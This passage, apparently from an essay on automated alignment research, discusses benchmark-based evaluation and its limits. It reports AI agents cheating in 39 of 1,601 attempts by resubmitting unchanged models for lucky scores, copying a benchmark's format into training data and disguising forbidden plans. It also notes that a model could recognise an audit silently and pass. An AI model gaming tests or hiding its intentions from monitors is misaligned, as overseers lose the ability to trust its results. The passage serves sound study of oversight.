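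The monitors also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Others imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these became a reported method, but the monitors depended partly on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning. In the work on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that increased evaluation awareness, but they also relied on what the model said to measure that awareness, so a model that had learned to recognise the audit without saying so could have passed.

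*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the worst errors will occur in work that is hard to check. Automated research could then produce a convincing case that a model is safe, with mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice. Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks partly to avoid this problem. They also concede that a new or very rare failure may have no benchmark, which would leave agents without a score to improve.

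On this evidence, automation makes a good set of metrics more valuable and increases the danger of relying on just one. Agents need several different tests, checks on helpfulness and general ability, and some tests they never see. This conflicts with the CAIS preference for a single, unchanging public test. People are also left with the slower job of checking that the tests are sound. Chen and colleagues read about 25 questions and 25 answers from each benchmark by hand before using it, and the agents then made about 150 attempts to raise the score.
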